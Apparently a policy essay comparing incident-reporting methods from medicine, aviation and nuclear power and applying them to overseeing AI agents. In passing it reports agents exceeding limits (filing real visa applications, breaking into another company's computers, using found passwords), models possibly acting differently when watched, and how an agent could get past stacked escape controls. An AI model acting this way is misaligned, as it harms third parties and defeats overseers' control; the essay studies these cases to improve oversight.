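One common version is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis described in 2001. The analyst takes the share of one drug's reports that name a particular reaction, and divides it by the same share for all other drugs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

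| | Reports that name liver injury | Reports that do not | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury appears in 20 of drug A's 200 reports, or 10%. For all other drugs, it appears in 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. The ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. In general, if the four inner cells are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the row below, the ratio is *a*/(*a* + *b*) divided by *c*/(*c* + *d*).

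A ratio of 10 means that liver injury takes up ten times as large a share of drug A's reports, which is a reason to look more closely but does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. The method's advantage is that a general change in reporting cancels out. If a publicity campaign doubled every number in the top row, the ratio would still be 10, whereas a simple tally of liver injuries would double.

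Evans and colleagues suggested following up a drug and reaction if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and a chi-squared test gave a value of at least 4. If the drug and the reaction were unrelated, a value that high would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. They tried this on 15 newly marketed drugs in the United Kingdom and got 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, and another 13% were probably symptoms of the illness being treated. The remaining 80 needed further evaluation.

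Most of these signals were not new, so by that measure they were not early warnings. Still, the known side effects are some evidence that the method detects real problems, and a national regulator can manage 80 leads. Someone then has to read the individual cases, because the ratio cannot show whether the drug caused the reaction.

Publicity can distort the ratio if it affects reports of one reaction more than reports of others. Suppose that news stories about rashes lead to 800 extra reports of rash for drug A. Its total rises to 1,000, so the 20 liver injuries make up only 2% of the reports and the ratio falls from 10 to 2, although the drug is just as harmful to the liver as before. Faasse and colleagues (2012) found an uneven increase of this kind in New Zealand after the maker of a thyroid medicine changed its formulation. Reports of side effects rose following television coverage, particularly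 reports of the symptoms that the bulletins had mentioned.

An AI regulator could make the same comparison using models instead of drugs and types of failure instead of reactions. If 10% of the reports about one model involved stolen passwords, compared with 1% for all other models, that model would deserve a closer look even if nobody knew how many people used it. But the comparison needs many reports, and those from a few developers may not be enough. It also needs everyone to use the same categories, because one company may file an incident under "unauthorised access" that another would file under "unexpected tool use".

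### Public databases of AI incidents

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, both rely mainly on news reports.

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide which cases to include, using rules that they revise as difficult cases come up, and they group all reports of one event under a single incident. The database covers harms and near harms "realized in the real world by the deployment of artificial intelligence systems", according to its own description, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?*. People who aren't sure whether an event qualifies are encouraged to submit it.

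The resulting collection is very mixed. The additions in April 2023 included a man arrested for stealing socks after a false facial match, scammers who faked videos of people's relatives, a chatbot that invented a sexual harassment accusation, and a delivery robot that had trouble with the terrain on a university campus. A criminal's use of a voice generator and a model's escape from its developer's controls are different problems with different remedies, but each counts as one incident.

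Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. AI use also grew quickly over that period, and the database does not track how much AI is used, so the increase cannot show whether AI became more dangerous per use.

The OECD's monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world, pick out those that appear to describe harm from AI, and group articles about the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. The monitor also records hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. It typically counts hundreds of events a month, while the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Since both describe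 the same world, most of that gap must come from how they collect events.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that the publicly reported incidents in these two collections are probably a small fraction of all AI incidents. They consider both collections better suited to holding developers publicly accountable than to government analysis. The reported incidents are also unlikely to be a random sample. Combs and Slovic (1979) compared newspaper coverage of deaths with mortality statistics and found that two US papers gave far more space to homicides and accidents than to diseases that killed many more people. If journalists select AI stories in a similar way, the databases will contain many reports of chatbots making scandalous claims and few of badly calibrated insurance models. Counting news stories therefore cannot fully protect a regulator from giving vivid events too much weight, because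 journalists choose what to cover partly for its vividness.

Press coverage also affects when incidents appear in a trend. Outsiders learned of the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed in May and August 2026 only when the company disclosed them, so a chart based on the dates of news stories would put such events in the month of disclosure.

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and concluded that some uncertainty was unavoidable. Reports often leave out the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system. Even deciding what counts as one incident can be difficult, for instance when a single flawed product affects thousands of people over several years. These problems make the annual totals a poor basis for policy, but the databases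 are still useful. Someone designing a new hiring system can look up how earlier ones failed, much as a pilot can search ASRS for reports about a particular airport.

### Whether minor events predict major ones

Counting minor events gives early warning of disasters only if the two are connected. The classic claim that they are comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he argued that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle, with major injuries at the top and harmless accidents at the base.

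The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is weak. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who later examined Heinrich's work, could not find the records behind it. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies in 1969 and got a different ratio, with one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Both ratios depend on what people consider worth recording, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in a bakery and an oil refinery.

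The triangle also combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the ratio of minor to major events is fixed, so a company that halves its number of cut fingers will also halve its deaths. The second is that minor and major events share causes, so studying a near miss can reveal how a disaster would happen. Only the second claim matters for early warning, and it does not require any particular ratio.

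Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) argued that earlier researchers had mixed up these claims and so had not tested the shared-cause idea properly. They tested it on UK railway incidents coded under 21 types of cause, comparing those that caused injury or death, those that caused damage, and near misses. If severe events had causes of their own, some types of cause should have been much more common among them. Only three of the 21 differed significantly between the three groups.

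They called this "qualified support", which seems right. A test can miss a real difference if there are too few cases, and 21 broad categories may hide differences in detail. For example, two events can both come under "poor communication" and have almost nothing else in common. But the study suggests that people can learn about serious accidents from near misses of the same kind, at least within one industry.

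Counting incidents can mislead when they have different causes from the disasters people want to prevent. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid erupted from a vent stack and the vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. That rate mostly reflects falls, strains and cuts, and a refinery can get better at preventing those while its valves and alarms deteriorate.

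The refinery did have relevant precursors. The Board found that the vent system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most earlier start-ups. Even a small tally of those events would have pointed to the equipment involved in the later deaths. Texas City therefore counts against the fixed ratio but, if anything, supports the claim about shared causes. An AI regulator could repeat BP's mistake by treating a drop in false statements from chatbots as evidence that agents had become less likely to break out of test environments.

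On April 20, 2010, gas surged up a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. The rig, owned by Transocean, had gone seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on this record.

Four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a crew on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, tested the barrier holding back the oil and gas and judged it sound. The barrier then failed while they were replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, as the Deepwater Horizon crew was doing when its well blew out. The North Sea crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation and an advisory about the event, but neither reached the Deepwater Horizon crew, according to the presidential commission that investigated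 the disaster. As with United's near miss in 1974, the lesson was recorded within one company but didn't reach the next crew that needed it. Counting lost-time injuries would not have helped, because that count leaves out near misses in which nobody is hurt.

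## The case for studying ordinary operation as well as failure

Transocean would have learned more from counting near misses than it did from counting injuries, but that count would have left out nearly all the work on its rigs. On most shifts a crew copes with late deliveries, awkward equipment and instructions that don't quite fit the job, finishes the work, and writes no report. Supporters of Safety-II think those shifts should be studied too. The best known of them, the Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel, uses the name Safety-I for the older habit of learning only from what went wrong.

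### The 9,999 operations nobody examines

Hollnagel co-wrote *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) for EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The paper begins by arguing that when an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, safety departments put nearly all their effort into that one failure and little into the 9,999 successes. In 2012 airlines had 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one for every 500,000 flights, so anyone who studied only the accidents ignored almost all of the flying.

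The arithmetic alone doesn't prove much, because a doctor learns more about a rare disease from the one patient who has it than from 9,999 who don't. Hollnagel's argument therefore also depends on the claim that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. Written procedures can't cover every situation, so people constantly adjust them to the time, staff and equipment they have. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally they combine to cause a failure.

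Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to prepare one patient's medicine at a time. When the ward is short of staff, a nurse prepares medicine for two patients together so both get it on time. She does this safely for months, until one night the two patients have similar names and she mixes them up. An investigator who starts from the mix-up will find a broken rule and may recommend enforcing it. Someone who had also watched ordinary nights might know that most nurses on the ward break the rule, and that enforcing it would make the medicine late unless the hospital hired more staff. Hollnagel calls the written procedure "work-as-imagined" and what the nurses do "work-as-done".

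Investigators mostly see the occasions that ended badly. If they learn that a crew skipped a checklist item before a crash, they still need to know how many crews skip it and land safely. People who count incidents have less to count as a system gets safer, until almost nothing is left. Hollnagel (2018), in *Implementing resilient health care*, adds that a count of failures measures the lack of safety rather than safety. Near-miss reports help, but somebody has to notice the near miss, and people stop seeing a shortcut as a near miss when everyone takes it.

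The Challenger accident shows what people can miss when they look only at failures. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, or O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. Participants in the discussion looked at earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern, since some had been warm and some cool. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights. It found that all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

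The commission could make this comparison because NASA had routinely recovered and inspected the boosters, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Accepting the need for such comparisons doesn't require accepting the rest of Safety-II. Medical researchers have long compared sick people with healthy ones without claiming that health and illness arise in the same way.

### How people study work that goes well

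EUROCONTROL advises organisations to watch people work and to study many frequent events in breadth rather than single severe events in depth. This is nearly the opposite of what the NTSB does after a major crash. It also differs from counting, because the purpose is to learn how people get the work done.

Hollnagel's tool for this is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst lists the functions a piece of work requires, describes how each one normally varies, and looks for ways the variations could reinforce one another. On the imaginary ward, the functions would include prescribing, delivering, preparing and giving the medicine. Late deliveries from the pharmacy or a night with few staff may be harmless alone, but when both happen together, nurses start preparing medicines in pairs. The analyst could then give the hospital an early warning to watch for late deliveries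 on thinly staffed nights.

Hospitals have also tried simpler methods. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 articles describing 16 tools, five of which nobody had tested empirically. It leaves out FRAM, which other reviews had covered. Few of the studies examined patient outcomes, and most assessed whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or made staff feel better.

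Learning from Excellence, which began in Birmingham, England, in 2014, has the most studies of any tool in their review. Staff report a colleague's good work, the colleague receives the praise, and a small team discusses some of the cases to see what others could copy. One British children's intensive care unit used it to encourage better antibiotic prescribing. Staff who prescribed well or gave new antibiotics promptly received a report on what they had achieved and why it mattered, and some also had a short interview about possible improvements. Use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. That reduction is useful if the unit had been giving too many antibiotics, but it does not show that the reports revealed an unknown hazard.

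A controlled study in Norway was less encouraging. Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, followed a unit where patients recover from anaesthesia. Nurses could use their phones to scan a code on a poster and describe a colleague's good work. Every other week a team chose two reports to examine, usually in a conversation of about five minutes, and displayed or read out what it had learned. After 16 months the researchers compared the unit's annual staff surveys with those of an intensive care unit that had not adopted the programme. Relative to that unit, work engagement, teamwork and working conditions had improved slightly and the safety climate had worsened slightly, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

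The two units differed in size, training and how ill their patients were, so the comparison is rough. The survey also measured attitudes, and a programme could reveal hazards without changing attitudes. A more basic problem is that Hollnagel's argument concerns ordinary work, while people report excellent work because it stands out. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) describes a Swedish neonatal unit that came closer to his idea by discussing work that had gone well, as well as errors, in daily staff meetings.

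Airlines may have the best method of studying ordinary operation, and it is older than the term Safety-II. Since the 1990s, some airlines have run Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and write down the difficulties the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it catches them. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Managers learn from the audits which errors are common on flights that nobody would have reported.

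### Why organisations miss the signs of disaster

Other researchers have asked why organisations overlook warnings. The sociologist Barry Turner read official inquiries into disasters and concluded, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that most had an incubation period, years in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about the hazard accumulated without anyone recognising what they meant. In October 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The same heap had slid in 1963, an older one nearby had slid in 1944, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But the industry thought the dangers of mining were underground, and it had no proper system for inspecting the heaps.

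Turner's argument supports collecting reports widely, including from outsiders, since the people in charge may not know what to look for. It gives less support to counting reports under fixed headings, because a coal board that did not regard waste heaps as a hazard would be unlikely to have had a category for them. Turner also worked backwards from disasters, so his evidence cannot show how often similar signs appeared without a disaster following.

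The American sociologist Diane Vaughan reexamined the Challenger disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that engineers had taken the O-ring damage seriously. They had seen it as early as 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated it, found reasons to think the seal would still hold, and accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted rather than against the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she stressed that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules.

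This counts against relying on investigations of single anomalies, at least when the investigators also need the next launch to go ahead. NASA would have done better to track all the damage against the original standard. Vaughan's account is also a problem for Safety-II, because the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times and those successes helped persuade people that the damage was tolerable. Studying ordinary operation can reveal this kind of drift, but it can also lead people to regard the drift as normal.

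In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one event follows another before anyone can step in. He thought serious accidents were eventually unavoidable in systems with both properties. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed.

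If Perrow is right, none of the three methods can reliably warn of the next accident, because it will probably involve a new combination of faults. A deep investigation could still show that a system is complex and tightly coupled. Perrow wanted people to simplify such systems, add slack or, in extreme cases, abandon them. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later objected that complexity and tight coupling were poorly defined and that the theory explained very few real accidents. Many disasters that look like unforeseeable combinations of faults were preceded by ordinary warnings, as Aberfan was.

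In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), the French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti argued that reports of serious incidents become worse at predicting disasters once a system is very safe. He was considering systems such as airlines and nuclear power, which have less than about one disaster per 100,000 or even per million operations. Their operators have mostly dealt with the failures that could cause a disaster alone, so the remaining disasters tend to come from combinations of small events, none of which would have seemed worth reporting. He also warned that an organisation that answers every report with another rule may make its system harder to run without making it safer.

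British railways are fairly safe too, yet Wright and van der Schaaf found that serious accidents and near misses there had mostly similar causes, so the loss of predictive value is probably gradual. Amalberti's point also probably doesn't apply to AI agents yet. Several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 involved plain breaches of limits, such as breaking into another company's computers. As long as failures are that obvious, counting and investigating them should still be worthwhile.

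### Leveson's and Cooper's objections

Nancy Leveson, whose CAST method also rejects the search for a single root cause, replied to Hollnagel in *Safety III* (2020) and again in *Safety-III* (2026), which is mainly about healthcare. She first objects that Safety-I bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers do. She says they work mainly to prevent accidents. For example, hospitals sterilise instruments to prevent infections, and aircraft designers use connectors that stop mechanics from joining the wrong wires. Investigating accidents is a small part of the work, done to find out which of the designers' assumptions were false. She calls her own approach "Safety-III". In it, engineers design the whole system, including its management and regulation, to control hazards.

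She also thinks "going right" is too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and poison a river on the same day, so more things going right does not necessarily mean fewer go wrong. She also sees no reason for an investigator to study how brakes usually work, since their designers already know.

Leveson's most serious objection is that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. If they skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one a massive overdose. The cause was a design flaw combined with a change in how its operators worked. Anyone who had studied only the outcomes of the earlier treatments would have become more confident in the machine. Watching the operators might have helped a little more, because the fault appeared only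 when they corrected their entries quickly, and they had become faster at doing so. But an observer would have needed some reason to think typing speed mattered.

One of Leveson's own cases partly supports Hollnagel. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. She had always omitted the drug before similar operations without causing harm, but this type of surgery was new to the hospital and required it. Nobody had told her, and she and the doctor each thought that someone else was responsible. The hospital had the same problem three times before anyone analysed it with Leveson's methods. To explain the case, the analysts had to understand the routine that had previously worked. Leveson would say that this is just good accident investigation, and she may be right.

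Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objects mainly to the lack of evidence for Safety-II and two related movements. Cooper, who works for a safety consultancy, found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that any of their propositions were valid or that they reduced injuries, although regulators in several countries had begun to adopt them. He also argued that their supporters still used traditional methods when they had a safety problem to solve. He called the article a position paper, so it is weaker evidence than a systematic review. The British antibiotic project had appeared the year before, but it measured prescribing rather than injuries, and the Norwegian study has since done little to weaken his case.

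Hollnagel does not seem to have published a detailed reply to either critic, but EUROCONTROL had already accepted some of their points in its paper. It called the two approaches complementary, said that organisations could continue to deal with most adverse events in familiar ways, and warned them to remain alert to failure. *safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, offers a sensible compromise by arguing that relying on people to adapt is dangerous but inevitable, so designers should reduce the need for it while others study how people do it.

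The two sides may disagree partly because they look at different industries. Leveson's examples of good practice come largely from aerospace, while many supporters of Safety-II work in hospitals, where incident reporting has been central to safety programmes. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argued that hospitals should not dismiss Safety-I merely because they had often practised it badly. On this view, a hospital whose incident reports lead to no changes might do better to fix its reporting than to start collecting success stories.

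The critics are more convincing on whether success teaches more than failure. Their objections are weaker against the narrower claim that people need to know what normal work looks like before they can say what was unusual about an accident. The Challenger disaster is good evidence for that claim.

### Reading ordinary agent transcripts

Little published work appears to apply Safety-II itself to frontier AI. Two papers from July 2026 use related ideas, but neither examines what AI agents do on an ordinary day. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for responsible AI from past disasters and cites Leveson's reply to Hollnagel. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows from studies of organisations, such as air traffic control centres, that run dangerous operations with few accidents. It turns these organisations' habits, including a preoccupation with failure,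 into rules for researchers about documentation and adversarial testing.

Hollnagel meant his theory for people. He thought that people adjust to circumstances, while a machine part either works or fails. AI agents are machines, but they adjust more as people do. When Anthropic's model could not load the practice visa form, it found the real one and submitted that. The same ability to find another route makes an agent useful when a link is broken or a program won't install. Investigators using Safety-II would ask what agents usually do when something blocks them, including in all the runs that nobody reported.

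The natural way to study ordinary operation is to read a random sample of agent transcripts, chosen regardless of whether the run succeeded or a monitor flagged it. Reviewers would compare each transcript with the instructions and note where the agent had worked around an obstacle, used a password it had not been given or gone beyond the task. This should be easier than watching nurses or pilots, because the transcript already records the work and there is no observer in the room to affect how anyone behaves. A model might still behave differently if it could tell that someone would read the transcript. Researchers have already found rule-breaking in agent runs that looked successful.

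A random sample also provides the exposure figure that voluntary reports lack. If four of 200 randomly chosen runs involve an agent using a password it happened to find, the best estimate is that 2% of all runs do, and that estimate doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of missing the behaviour. But if an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a sample of the same size has about a 99.8% chance of missing it. Reading random runs is therefore a good way to find common behaviours that could later cause harm, but not rare disasters.

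Studying ordinary operation also takes a lot of time. One agent run can fill hundreds of pages, so a developer would probably have another model read most of them, and that model might miss the same things as the one it was checking. Human reviewers could stop noticing a breach once they had seen it often enough, as NASA did, which is a reason to judge every transcript against the limits the developer originally set. Since developers hold the transcripts, a regulator would need the right to choose the sample itself. Otherwise a company could hand over 200 uneventful runs.

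## The case for counting everything and investigating a few

A regulator cannot read every transcript or investigate every incident in depth, so someone has to choose which ones to study. Supporters of a combined approach want companies to report a wide range of events in a form that takes little effort to file. Analysts would pick out the few events that look most revealing, and investigators would study those in depth. Their findings would then change how analysts read the other reports. If one investigation finds that agents escaped through the service that fetches software packages, an analyst can search older reports for odd requests to that service, including reports that looked trivial when they arrived.

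In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a system for AI incidents with mandatory reporting for some, voluntary and public channels for the rest, one standard classification, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases. US aviation already has a roughly similar system. Warren Randolph, who runs aviation investigations at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is also the agency's chief data officer. He traces the aviation system to a run of accidents in the 1990s, after which government and industry began to pool their data, according to Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

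Nuclear power has a more formal version, in which analysts calculate how close each minor event came to a disaster.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. The accident it most wants to prevent is core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break up or melt. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program covers events since 1969, and in that time only Three Mile Island has damaged a core. One accident is far too few to show a trend, so the program estimates the chance that each lesser event would have ended the same way. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process:

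1. **Screening.** Plants must report certain events to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read 100 to 200 of these reports a year and set aside about 85%. They keep those that meet a checklist, which includes losses of outside power and failures of safety equipment, and any other event that they think could have led to core damage.
2. **Review.** An analyst looks at each remaining event, sometimes with a quick worst-case calculation, and checks whether other equipment at the plant was out of service at the same time.
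3. **Modelling.** The analyst puts the event into a computer model of that particular plant. The model contains the sequences of failures that could end in core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analyst marks what really failed as failed, leaves everything else with its usual chance of failing, and considers whether the crew could have recovered.
4. **Calculation.** The model gives the conditional core damage probability, meaning the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.
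5. **Comparison.** An event that scores at least one in a million is normally a precursor. At one in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.

A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling. It has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts, and the operators have a last resort that fails once in 50. The core is damaged only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02, or two in a million. Now suppose one pump had already broken. Core damage then needs only two more failures, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.02, or 200 in a million. The reactor may survive both events undamaged, but the second scores 100 times higher. A real model adds up many such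 sequences and allows for a single mistake that disables both pumps.

On March 21, 2024, a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. The fire brigade put the fire out in 41 minutes. Analysts entered the shutdown and the partial loss of power into the Waterford model and got 6 × 10⁻⁶, or six in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

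That is above one in a million, but the fire did not count as a precursor. When an event shuts a reactor down, the NRC also calculates what that plant would score if it permanently lost its main water supply and its usual way of getting rid of heat. If that score is higher than one in a million, it becomes the threshold. For Waterford it was 18 in a million, three times the score of the fire. In July 2024 a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant scored four in a million and did count. The number of precursors in a year therefore depends partly on which plants had the events.

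In 2024 the program reviewed 165 reports, analysed 24 of them further and identified ten precursors. One of the ten was a generator failure that the program learned of through an inspection, because the plant had filed no event report. Even a mandatory reporting system with decades of practice needs inspections to find events that go unreported.

The scores also show why a simple tally can mislead. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Counting all 74 equally would have given nearly all the weight to the other 72, which together accounted for about 35%.

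The check for overlapping faults partly answers Amalberti's worry that disasters in very safe systems come from combinations of events that nobody would report as serious. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and analysts determine that it could not have worked since the last successful test. The plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month. Either outage is routine alone, but during those five days neither generator would have started. Analysts can find such overlaps only if they have records of both faults, and plants often don't have to report the failure of one component when a backup exists.

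### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a false signal closed a water valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. After opening nine times, the relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators' gauge for the amount of water in the system showed the level rising, so they cut back the emergency water that was replacing the loss. About 20 minutes later they realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind the stuck one. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel survived.

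Eighteen months later, at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators made the same mistake. But this reactor had been running at almost full power, and the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in his article *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014).

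Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency water on, but the warning got lost inside the company. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either. The President's Commission on the accident found that the company and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings of this kind, and thought that acting on the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident.

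The Davis-Besse warning was new, early and specific, so it meets all three tests of early warning. It came from close study of one harmless event, and it failed because nobody was responsible for telling the people who ran the other reactors.

According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee reviewing the NRC's methods recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors, but the NRC did not set up its precursor program until the summer of 1979, after the accident. The program's first major report appeared in 1982.

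The program might still have missed Davis-Besse. The NRC later gave the event a score of one in 1,000, which just qualifies as significant. Its list contains 36 significant precursors from before Three Mile Island, of which 29 scored higher than Davis-Besse and none scored lower. The highest score, four in ten, went to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An agency with the resources to investigate only the top five or ten events on that list would have left out Davis-Besse, the event that most resembled the accident at Three Mile Island.

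These scores are rough because the NRC used simplified calculations until 1992, and they may give too little weight to the chance that operators would turn off the water themselves. Still, they show that the incidents most likely to end in disaster aren't necessarily the most instructive. Davis-Besse was valuable because it revealed a mistake that well-trained people would make again.

Counting by plant would have been more suggestive. Davis-Besse had three significant precursors within 11 weeks in the autumn of 1977. It appears seven times on the full list of 57, more than any other plant. The last of those entries is from 2002, when workers found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Choosing the plant after the fact invites hindsight bias, but an agency keeping such a tally would have had a reason to examine Davis-Besse closely long before 2002.

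### Why nobody can yet do this for AI

To score the Hugging Face break-in as the NRC scores a reactor event, an analyst would first have to choose which outcome's probability to calculate. The NRC uses core damage, a physical condition that engineers can define. A catastrophe caused by an AI agent could mean mass deaths, the collapse of a power grid, or a model copying itself somewhere nobody can shut it down, and each would need its own sequences of events. The analyst would then have to list the controls along each sequence and estimate how often each fails.

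Frontier AI does not appear to have a validated model of this kind, and the rarity of catastrophe only partly explains why. Meltdowns are also rare, but reactor models rely on records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, which plants can collect because they test the same equipment for decades. An AI developer may replace both its AI model and the monitoring software within months, which leaves little time to collect comparable records.

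Agents also make it harder to assume that failures are independent. Unlike a failed pump, an agent blocked by one control may try another route. Suppose that a developer has three controls, and each stops 99 escape attempts in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if an agent skilled enough to get past the first control has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the figure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2,500 in a million. Assuming independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 2,500.

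Reactor models are still incomplete after more than 40 years. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them in 2017 and began using them for high winds in 2020. Most leave out fires and floods inside the plant, although a fire has the highest score on the NRC's list.

AI developers and regulators could copy the first two steps of the NRC's method without having the model. For each incident, they could list which controls failed, which held, and whether the ones that held were there by design. The visa applications seem to have had no consequences because the State Department never processed them. Anthropic neither built nor controlled that safeguard, so the incident deserves more attention than its lack of harm suggests. Such a list would help distinguish incidents where planned safeguards prevented harm from those where luck did, though it would not give a probability, and people would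 disagree about what counts as a separate control.

### Two proposals from 2026

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes that governments require most of the combined approach. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, including those that happen during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine those that are serious enough. To make these investigations possible, the rules would specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever was running it.

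He also proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, someone would check that they did, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. Davis-Besse strongly supports this last recommendation, because two organisations had studied that event and the lesson still did not reach the other control rooms.

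Kara's proposal would go well beyond California's current law. Deciding what "sufficiently serious" should mean for a near miss is harder, because its seriousness depends on harm that did not happen.

The second proposal comes from industry. On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. None of these five is one of the four developers that disclosed unauthorised agent actions that year.

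Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify affected organisations, look for controls that keep failing, and run structured reviews of the model, its tools, the monitoring, the people operating it and its suppliers. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other companies. Publishing these may be the most practical part of the plan, because a company can more easily run a test on its own systems than apply a general lesson.

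The announcement cites ASRS as a model but wrongly describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents, which ASRS leaves to the NTSB. SAFE would both collect reports in confidence and review the serious cases. That makes it easier to connect cases, but a company may be less willing to report a small, embarrassing incident if the same body might later examine it in depth.

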